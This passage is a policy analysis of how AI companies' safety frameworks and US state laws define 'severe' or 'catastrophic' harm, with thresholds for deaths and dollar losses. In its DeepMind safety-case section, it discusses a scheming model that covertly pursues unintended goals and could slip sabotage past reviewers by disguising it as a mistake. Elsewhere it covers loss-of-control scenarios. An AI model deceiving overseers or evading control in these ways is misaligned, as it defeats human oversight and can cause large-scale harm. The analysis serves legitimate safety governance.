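External review doesn't fully solve this problem. Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether they disagree with its main claims, and METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. But a reviewer who disagrees that catastrophic risk is low may estimate the danger differently or just define "catastrophe" differently. Anthropic acknowledges that, under its flexible approach, one party's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Comparisons between companies are already hard because their frameworks define risk tiers and thresholds differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

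For weapons, the objections to relying on the plain meaning are stronger than the arguments for it. The 2023 policy introduced its figures with "for example", which gave readers a rough idea of scale without excluding harms that are larger or harder to count. The comparison with COVID-19 now serves a similar purpose. Anthropic could add a benchmark of this kind for known chemical and biological weapons with little downside. For misalignment, a death toll would help much less than stating how much the probability of a global catastrophe must rise for the increase to count as "substantial".

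## Google DeepMind: a safety case reviewed without a definition of severe harm

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, also has a policy that gives no figure for how much harm counts. The policy uses OpenAI's term, "severe harm", without OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties. In 2026, outside reviewers had to write their own definition of the term to assess a published argument that a Gemini model could not cause severe harm.

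### "Severe" and "significant" in the current framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*. Its main capability thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, the company traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need.

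For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation use the same phrase. The thresholds for automated AI research instead describe how far a model speeds up or takes over the researchers' work.

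The phrase would be ambiguous even with a number. Suppose a model adds a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths, and the wording doesn't specify whether that expected harm or the attack itself has to be "severe".

Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is "significant but not severe". The two so far cover weapons and a model's ability to get around human oversight. The framework now has a rudimentary two-level severity scale, but its new glossary defines neither "significant" nor "severe". Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. A model at a tracked level needs only an assessment of the remaining risk. The framework does not make clear which requirement applies to a model that could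 help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 200 people. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower tier but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind estimated how much harm various weapons scenarios might cause, using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's own judgement. It used these figures to decide which scenarios to prioritise, but warned that the estimates were highly uncertain. Its description of this work includes no death tolls.

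Google DeepMind's earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for weapons, an early warning set slightly below the critical level. The company then revised its framework to assess expected harm more directly. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the revised version, which Google DeepMind describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The new method may well be better, but nobody outside the company can check that calibration without knowing how much harm counts as severe.

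Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53. A TensorFeed comparison from about June 2026 lists none for Google. Version 3.1 does not explain how "severe harm" relates to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Why the company leaves the line to society

Google DeepMind's fullest explanation of severe harm is in a technical paper by its researchers, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and use the term to separate two ways of managing risk. For most risks, they want developers to release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then fix them, because rules made too early can reduce the benefits without preventing much harm. For severe harms, they consider it unacceptable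 to wait and see what happens. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation. The definition therefore determines when a developer has to act before there is clear evidence of danger.

Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold unspecified. They don't count harm that happens regularly as severe, such as a self-driving car crash, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes too, but they do count risks that would permanently destroy humanity as clearly severe. Whether anything in between counts "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", so they leave that to society, guided by its collective tolerance for risk and its understanding of harm.

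A good argument supports this position. A company that sells AI benefits from a high floor for what counts as severe harm, because it then has fewer harms to guard against. The people who might die have no say in the company's policy. In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable.

But the regularity test doesn't narrow the range much. Floods that kill more than 100 people happen every year. An AI-assisted chemical attack with the same death toll would not be severe if "regularly" refers to the size of the loss, but it could be if the word refers to the kind of event, because such attacks don't happen regularly.

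### The reviewers' own definition

In May 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in a particular deployment even if it was misaligned. The team argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The argument also relied on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

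Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers, with experience in fields such as safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

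The reviewers found that the safety case gave examples of severe harm, such as cyberattacks, but no definition or threshold. They would have expected a safety case in medicine to specify outcomes for patients, and one in the car industry to use a scale of injuries. They also objected that Google DeepMind had not explained why it offered no assurance about smaller harms.

To continue their review, the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, in a single incident. They based this on New York's RAISE Act, which has the same floor as California's SB 53, and on the "severe" level used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The British level covers 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic impact. The death and casualty figures clearly come from the British source, while the $1 billion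 matches New York's figure and is close to the bottom of the British range.

Read literally, the range of 100 to 1,000 deaths would exclude an attack that killed 5,000 people. An upper limit is useful for defining one level of a scale, but not for setting a minimum threshold. The reviewers presumably meant more than 100 deaths, which is the figure they give in an appendix.

The review's definition is narrower than New York's on harm to people but broader on financial loss. An attack that killed ten people and severely injured 500 would meet New York's definition but not the review's. The review counts financial losses of any kind, while New York counts damage to property. This difference affects the review's main example.

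### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, without any deception. They considered two especially clear.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers estimate that the losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That is probably too confident, because the headline of the article they cite gives only an upper estimate, that the outage could cost the UK economy "up to £2.3bn". But the outage was global, so the total very likely exceeded $1 billion even if UK losses were much lower than the reviewers estimate.

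On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code. Within 45 minutes its system had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. That loss is less than half of the reviewers' minimum for severe harm, so it does not meet their definition. Their summary of findings mentions only CrowdStrike.

Both accidents cost far less than OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Two billion dollars is 1% of $200 billion, and Knight's loss is less than 0.25% of it.

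| Definition of severe harm | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Do the accidents disprove the premise about employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues: losses above $1 billion | Severe | Not severe | Yes, because of CrowdStrike |
| OpenAI: hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not severe | Not severe | No |
| Google DeepMind: significant harm to humanity | Probably not severe | Probably not severe | Probably not, but the company has set no figure |

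The CrowdStrike outage might not have counted under New York's property-damage test either, since it mainly interrupted business and destroyed little property. The reviewers' strongest counterexample therefore depends on both how high they set their threshold and which kind of loss they chose to count.

If the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm, it is good evidence against the safety case, even though the outage was an accident and the safety case concerns deliberate sabotage. The reviewers argue that the damage required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. If an honest mistake can get past those checks, a misaligned model might get a harmful change past them by making it look like a mistake, which would take much less than expert skill at stealth.

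Google DeepMind could reply that the CrowdStrike outage was not severe. Shah and colleagues find it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm. They say that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, partly because severe harm is "a very high bar". This is easier to reconcile with the outage if their threshold for severe harm is well above a loss of a few billion dollars. But that is only an inference, and readers of the safety case should not have to infer the threshold.

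A higher threshold for severe harm would make the safety case's main claim easier to defend but less reassuring. If the threshold were $200 billion, the safety case could succeed even if the model could cause a $50 billion loss. Google DeepMind would need much stronger evidence for a $1 billion threshold, because the safety case would have to rule out far more. Without a stated threshold, readers may think the safety case rules out smaller losses when its argument rules out only larger ones.

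Raising the floor would not fix the whole argument. The reviewers found that the company supported its premise about employees with only a short analogy to human oversight, without case studies or formal threat modelling. They also could not tell whether the planned "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A faulty change to one of those products could affect far more devices than CrowdStrike's update did, so the harm might exceed even a very high floor.

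### Who should set the figure

The reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, disagree with Google DeepMind's reason for leaving society to decide what counts as severe harm. They argue that until society reaches a consensus, the company has to make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers.

A company can state the scope of an argument without deciding what society should tolerate. An engineer who certifies a bridge for 40-tonne lorries has not decided how heavy lorries should be. Similarly, Google DeepMind could say that a safety case covers single incidents that kill more than 1,000 people, and leave others to judge whether that is enough. It already has to draw some line whenever it decides whether a model could add harm "at severe scale". If the framework omits the figure, the company's staff still make that decision, not society, and nobody else can see where they have drawn the line.

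Society has also begun to answer the question since Shah and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2025. California passed SB 53 later that year, and the law was in force when version 3.1 of the framework appeared. Google DeepMind may have good reasons to reserve "severe" for harm worse than the law's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it could now explain those reasons by reference to that threshold.

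The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* likewise criticised the updated frameworks of five companies, including Google DeepMind, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

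The missing definition may not have mattered much for the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on the model's release or had meant it only as research. Under version 3.1, however, a safety case is part of the release decision for any model that reaches a critical level, and it must show that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

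## Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA: other company definitions

Unlike OpenAI's framework, the newest frameworks from Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA set no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Meta describes scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe, while xAI, Microsoft and Amazon rely on adjectives such as "severe" without defining them. NVIDIA gives severity a numerical score, but the score doesn't depend on how many people are hurt.

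The newest texts are Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's framework has the same title as OpenAI's compliance framework. Amazon's is undated, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already listed it in March 2025.

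| Company | Version | Words that describe the harm | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity" | Described scenarios |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | "significant or severe outcomes" | Undefined adjective |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "national security and at-scale public safety risks" | Undefined adjective |
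| Amazon | Public by March 2025 | "severe public safety risks" | Undefined adjective |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | "duration + speed of onset" | Numerical score that ignores the size of the harm |

In December 2025, METR listed 12 companies with published policies. None of them was Chinese, although Zhipu.ai had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a policy.

### xAI's figure and its removal

xAI, which develops the Grok models, had a figure for about 16 months. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February 2025, the company said it would focus on requests that posed a foreseeable risk of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. If Grok had helped someone plan a mass shooting that killed 150 people, the attack would have exceeded 100 deaths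 but would not have been one of the named kinds. Grok's stronger safeguards were still supposed to apply, because they also covered requests for help with mass violence. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) kept the same figure in August.

On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced this wording with California's definition. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes the law in a footnote and covers risks that include, but are not limited to, catastrophic risk as California defines it. The change lowered the threshold for harm to people. A chemical attack that killed 60 people, or killed ten and seriously injured 45, would now count. The new definition also covers models that escape human control, which the earlier figure did not.

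For cyberattacks, however, California's definition is narrower in one way, since it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker shut down a power grid by directing a model step by step, and 150 people died, the attack would have met xAI's old definition but probably not California's. xAI could still address such an attack because its framework was not limited to the legal definition.

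The December framework also set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI did not explain how either limit related to a risk of 50 deaths.

The June 2026 version does not include the casualty figure or these two limits, and it does not mention SB 53. xAI says it checks whether new kinds of risk meet "our significance and severity thresholds", but does not state those thresholds. It also refers to "risk tiers" without describing them.

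European law probably explains much of the new wording. According to METR, xAI has signed the EU Code of Practice, and EU officials could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, about a month after the new framework took effect. xAI credits the Code for its four risk areas, which now include harmful manipulation. The European rules set no casualty figure, so a framework written for them does not need one. But that does not explain why xAI removed its existing figure. It is still subject to California's law, and OpenAI's compliance framework shows that one document can serve both sets of rules.

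### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta begins with the outcomes it wants to prevent, then describes threat scenarios that could cause them. It chooses the outcomes by four criteria much like the Frontier Model Forum's, including that the effects be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta adds that it must be able to simulate part of the path to the harm.

Meta currently lists eight qualifying outcomes, which cover 12 scenarios. Three outcomes involve cyberattacks, three involve chemical and biological weapons, and two involve loss of control. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, and then requires safeguards that reduce the risk to the lowest level before release. Until April 2026, the model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, which was a harder standard to meet. The revision therefore made more models subject to safeguards without changing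 how large a harm must be to qualify.

Meta roughly ranks its weapons outcomes by severity. It worries about people with low or moderate skill obtaining "medium-impact" weapons, and about skilled groups obtaining "high-impact" ones. This makes sense because far more people have moderate skills than expert ones, so a less deadly weapon could still add a lot of risk. But Meta does not say how many people a medium-impact weapon might kill.

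Meta's two outcomes for loss of control are failures of oversight. In one, the company can no longer judge whether a model is safe before releasing it, and in the other it can no longer monitor what the model does. Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow. As with Anthropic's example of sabotage, either outcome can occur without any deaths.

### What a scenario adds to a figure, and what it leaves out

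A description can be more useful to testers than a number, as in Meta's first cyber scenario. An AI system helps an attacker break into an organisation whose security is typical for its type, much faster or more cheaply than they could without advanced AI. The attacker then moves between computers on the network and demands a ransom or steals valuable secrets.

Testers can reproduce those steps. Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving the challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to more realistic tests. Meta would confirm the rating if, for example, the model fully compromised a simulated corporate network without setting off the standard alarms. Testers could not work out from a $1 billion threshold that they should build that network, or which defences to put in it.

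The scenario does not specify how much damage is enough, though. Meta's description requires "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". A ransom attack that cost a manufacturer $20 million would follow the scenario closely and be a significant loss for the manufacturer, but few people would call it devastating to humanity, as Meta's general definition requires. It would also fall far below California's $1 billion threshold.

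The ambiguity of "significant financial loss" also affects Meta's tests. In Meta's second cyber scenario, a model finds and exploits software flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. A model can be rated High if it produces a working attack on a "critical" flaw in popular software. Meta defines a critical flaw as one that could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or "significant financial loss". The testers therefore have to decide how large a loss is significant before they can interpret the result.

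A numerical threshold can also cover attacks that no written scenario describes. If a model helped someone build a radiological bomb that killed 150 people, the attack would have exceeded xAI's earlier threshold of 100 deaths. Meta has no scenario for radiological weapons, which it leaves for further research. It argues that, at least for nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is obtaining the materials, which an AI model cannot supply.

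A scenario can include losses that build up over many small events. Meta's third cyber outcome involves scams in which AI finds victims, gains their trust and moves the stolen money. If a model ran 50,000 scams and took $30,000 from each victim, the losses would total $1.5 billion. California's single-incident rule would probably exclude this campaign because no single theft comes close to $1 billion. Meta's scenario covers it, although the effects may not clearly meet the requirement that they be immediate or impossible to remedy.

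A company can define harm using both numerical thresholds and specific scenarios. xAI's 2025 wording combined a threshold of 100 deaths with named kinds of attack. Meta could similarly keep its scenarios but replace "significant financial loss" with an amount. Setting an amount would be harder for loss of control, because the outcome has no direct cost to measure.

### Public safety at Microsoft and Amazon

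Microsoft's framework covers "at-scale public safety risks", and the company's general AI governance programme handles other risks. "At-scale" could refer to one event that harms many people or to a small harm repeated many times. Microsoft says it considers severity and likelihood when it identifies a new risk, but it doesn't publish a rating scale for either. It also draws on the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which describes harm "felt on a large scale" and is no more precise.

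Phishing attacks trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Microsoft does not indicate how much phishing would make the risk "at-scale", so its treatment of phishing is hard to compare with Meta's. If a model partly automates simple phishing for an unskilled attacker, Microsoft rates the capability Medium and allows release. Meta includes phishing among the scams that could have a catastrophic outcome if AI greatly increased their scale. The two companies may have very different volumes of phishing in mind.

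Microsoft rates models at one of four "risk levels": Low, Medium, High or Critical. Like OpenAI's levels, these describe what a model can do. For a known chemical or biological threat, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to someone with, for example, a science degree, and Critical if it makes the task much easier for someone with little skill. Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, which it added to its framework in February 2026.

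Amazon has three capability thresholds and says a model that crosses one could cause "severe public safety risks". On the previous page, it says the same capabilities could cause "significant harm to the public". Google DeepMind uses "significant" and "severe" for two different levels of harm, while Amazon appears to treat them as equivalent, so readers cannot compare the two companies by these words alone.

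Amazon's thresholds partly show what the company means by "severe". A model crosses the first if it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Read literally, this includes both a crude chemical device that could kill three people and a pathogen that could kill three million. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it helps a moderately skilled attacker find new, "high-value" software flaws and automate their use. The threshold for AI research is partly circular, because it applies when a model can fully automate the development of other models that "will pose severe risk". Amazon's examples of that risk are more advanced weapons and cyberattacks, the same kinds of harm as in the first two thresholds.

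### NVIDIA's severity score

NVIDIA supplies most of the chips used to train AI and also develops its own models, although it said in August 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. Simkin and colleagues explain how it would assess one. They define risk as likelihood times severity times observability, which they calculate as follows:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

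Frequency ranges from 1 to 4. Each of the other terms scores 0.5, 1 or 2, so severity and observability also range from 1 to 4, and the total ranges from 1 to 64. A permanent harm scores 2 for duration and an instantaneous one scores 2 for speed of onset, so a harm that is both has the maximum severity of 4.

The number of victims does not affect the score. An industrial accident that instantly kills one worker scores 4 for severity, because the death is permanent and sudden. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people scores 2.5, because its gradual onset scores 0.5. If both were equally likely and equally hard to observe, the accident would receive the higher risk score.

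Multiplying the terms can also rank a frequent minor fault above a rare, serious harm, because the highest frequency score is only four times the lowest. A very unlikely chemical attack that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random would score 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A frequent fault that briefly recommends the wrong film, but is equally sudden, hidden and random, would score 4 × 2.5 × 4 = 40.

Simkin and colleagues consider the relative level of risk across models more informative than any individual score. In one example, safeguards reduce a disinformation risk from 49 to 5, but no combination of the permitted scores gives 49. The nearest possible totals are 48 and 64, so the example probably only shows how to fill in the form. Independently of this formula, NVIDIA automatically places any frontier model in the highest of five preliminary risk categories, which requires a detailed assessment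 and approval by an independent committee.

The score could help engineers decide which safeguards to add, since sudden hazards leave less time to respond. But it cannot show whether a harm is catastrophic, and NVIDIA does not specify a total score at which it would withhold a model.

### Who adopted California's figure

None of the five companies' newest policies includes SB 53's figure. Only xAI adopted it, in its main policy, where it remained for the first six months the law was in force. None of the five appears to have published a separate compliance framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, although a less prominent document may exist.

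Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, partly in response to SB 53. It runs its initial assessment on any model the law covers, but judges the danger by its own standard, which it does not define.

Meta may have done something similar. Its framework does not mention California's SB 53, but it applies to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, about the same threshold as the law's. Its description of possible harm from drones and other machines also includes the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which appears in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta therefore probably knew about California's figure when it wrote "significant financial loss" instead.

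## American laws: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion

The figure missing from those five policies appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. The law applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their assessments of that risk whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The term "catastrophic risk" also helps determine when the law protects a safety employee who reports a danger.

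### The definition, clause by clause

In outline, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model behaves in one of three listed ways.

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The death toll is 200 times the law's floor of 50, but the law provides no way to decide whether so small a chance is material. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces a letter in which business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained of similar vagueness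 in the bill's whistleblower protections. They considered "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk too subjective a test and wanted a "brightline threshold".

The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Deployment means giving third parties access, so the other three terms extend the definition to models that a company has not released. If thieves copied an unreleased model from a company's servers and used it to make a nerve agent, the risk would have come from storage. The model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. A model that cuts the time a chemist needs to make a weapon from three years to six months has probably contributed materially, although the law does not specify how much help is enough.

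Deaths and serious injuries count equally towards the 50, and on the natural reading they can be added together. An attack that kills exactly 50 people and seriously injures nobody else does not meet the threshold. The opening summary of the committee's September analysis shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", which omits injuries. The figure in OpenAI's compliance framework also omits them.

The $1 billion covers damage to or loss of property, so unlike OpenAI's "economic damage", it may leave out lost wages and trade. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data or stolen trade secrets may count as well as wrecked buildings. A fall in the value of a company's shares is excluded. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and data, and the victim's market value then fell by $4 billion, only the $300 million would count. Legislators added the exclusion for share value late, as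 one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

"Single incident" has no definition either. One release of a pathogen is presumably one incident, even if people die over many months. A computer worm that spreads by itself through 10,000 companies is plausibly one incident. But if a model broke into the same 10,000 companies one by one, a court might count 10,000 incidents, each far below $1 billion, even if the total damage were the same. If a model escaped its developer's control and then committed a hundred thefts, either the escape or each theft could count as the incident.

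The last part of the definition lists what the model must do in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A model that repeats a published safety manual therefore does not create a catastrophic risk by doing so. The developer would find it harder to rely on this exclusion if the model combined facts from 40 scientific papers into working instructions, because nobody had published the facts in that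 form. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### The harm and the conduct must both be present

To meet the definition, a risk must involve harm above the floor, and that harm must come from one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Assembly committee applied the incident and conduct requirements to harm to people as well as property damage. After setting out the figures for both, it wrote in its analysis that "such harm must arise from a single incident" in which the model does one of the three things. The law has no comma before "arising from a single incident", so a reader could apply those requirements to the property damage alone.

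Some widely available summaries describe the definition differently. In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, lists the casualty and damage figures as the first of four alternatives, with the three kinds of conduct as the others. On that reading, a model that could evade its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if the worst likely result was a deleted file. CalMatters' news summary of the bill, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, gives the figures but omits the conduct. A later paper by the Forum's analyst Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, correctly presents the definition as requiring both the harm and one of the kinds of conduct.

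The difference matters most for very large harms that come about in some other way. If a model advised a terrorist on building an ordinary truck bomb that killed 200 people, the death toll would be four times the floor. But the attack would not count, because the bomb is not one of the listed weapons, a person carried out the attack, and the model remained under control. If a model that set drug doses for a hospital made an error that killed 80 patients, that would probably not count either. The model may have acted without oversight, but an unintentional error is not normally murder or assault.

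Conversely, a model might give expert-level help with a poison that could kill at most five people, which is listed conduct, but the harm is too small to qualify. An employee who had read only the four-item summary might expect legal protection for reporting either danger as a catastrophic risk, and might not have it.

### How the figures moved

The California Legislature's first attempt, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and did not specify a number of people. It covered "mass casualties" from weapons, cyberattacks or a model's own criminal conduct. Damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks or the model's criminal conduct also qualified, even without mass casualties. The $500 million threshold already appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft. The bill also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". The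 definition mattered more than the one in SB 53 because the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the earlier bill, introduced SB 53 in 2025. It required developers to disclose how they manage risks but did not forbid them to release a model. According to the Assembly committee's analysis that July, the draft set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". By 5 September, the threshold for deaths and serious injuries had fallen to more than 50 people.

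The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally set the floor for harm at 100 people or $1 billion. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

| Text | People | Money | Can several events be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million in damage | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks |
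| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No rule against it |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | No |

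Between July and September, SB 53 lowered its threshold for the number of people harmed but narrowed the rest of its definition. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law counts only a single incident. In the July draft, it was enough for a model to assist in a cyberattack, but the enacted law requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

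Suppose a gang used a model to write and aim ransomware that shut down a group of hospitals, and 120 patients died. The July draft would have covered that risk, but the enacted law probably doesn't. Only the enacted law covers the risk of a nerve agent attack with 60 casualties. It is therefore hard to say which version is stricter overall.

SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold every year in line with California's consumer prices. SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold, so inflation will slowly lower its real value. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money.

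### No stated reason for 50 or for $1 billion

The Assembly committee's two analyses of SB 53 give no reason for the figures in their discussion of the bill's scope. The July analysis comes closest, describing the "high threshold" as one that captures "only the most dire situations". That supports a high number, but it would support 500 people as well as 100. Two months later, the figure had dropped from 100 people to 50, and the analysis no longer included that sentence.

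The September analysis also lists the main amendments since the committee last voted on the bill, including a higher revenue threshold, lower fines and the exclusion for share values. The list omits the reduction of the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. That change widened the bill, whereas legislators made the listed amendments to narrow it in response to objections. They may have lowered the threshold in exchange for the single-incident rule and the narrower list of conduct, but the analysis does not confirm this.

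The committee did explain why the definition covers certain kinds of conduct. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee said each kind of conduct listed would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. This reasoning helps explain why the definition includes help with a biological weapon, but not why the threshold is 50 people rather than 500.

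Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also does not explain the rise from $500 million to $1 billion. In the passages the committee quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, but he did not object to its harm threshold.

The pairing of 100 people with $1 billion predates the July draft. xAI used it in February 2025, and New York's bill had nearly the same figures. Legislators may have borrowed these round numbers. A round number can be a fine boundary, as speed limits show, but without a reason for it, nobody can tell when it has become too high or too low.

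The change also doubled the implied value of a casualty, because legislators changed one figure and left the other alone. By the calculation applied earlier to OpenAI's two documents, one death or serious injury was equivalent to $10 million of damage in the July draft and $20 million in the enacted law. Legislators may never have intended the two thresholds to be compared this way.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

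New York soon adopted California's definition. Gluck reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. The New York State Assembly's amended text has the same figures and single-incident rule.

The amendment removed a test that would have favoured developers. In the version that New York's legislature first passed, harm done by a person using a model counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. A company could have argued that an attack by a lone extremist, though always possible, was never a probable consequence of its activities. That argument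 is much weaker under California's wording, "materially contribute".

Illinois adopted the same definition in July 2026 with SB 315. Three large states now share a threshold, so a developer does not need a separate casualty figure for each.

Federal proposals have been less settled. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, dropped the single-incident rule. There is a good case for this, because AI makes it easy to repeat a small crime many times. The campaign of 50,000 scams in the discussion of Meta's policy does $1.5 billion of harm whether or not it counts as one incident.

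But if a law adds up every harm, a popular model could exceed the threshold through unrelated cases. If a model has 100 million users and contributes to a serious injury for one in a million of them each year, the total is 100 injuries a year, twice California's figure. The list of conduct would exclude many of these cases, though not all.

SB 53's July draft had a better solution than either extreme. It counted a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have added together the 50,000 thefts in one campaign but not unrelated accidents. The committee's September analysis does not explain why legislators removed those words.

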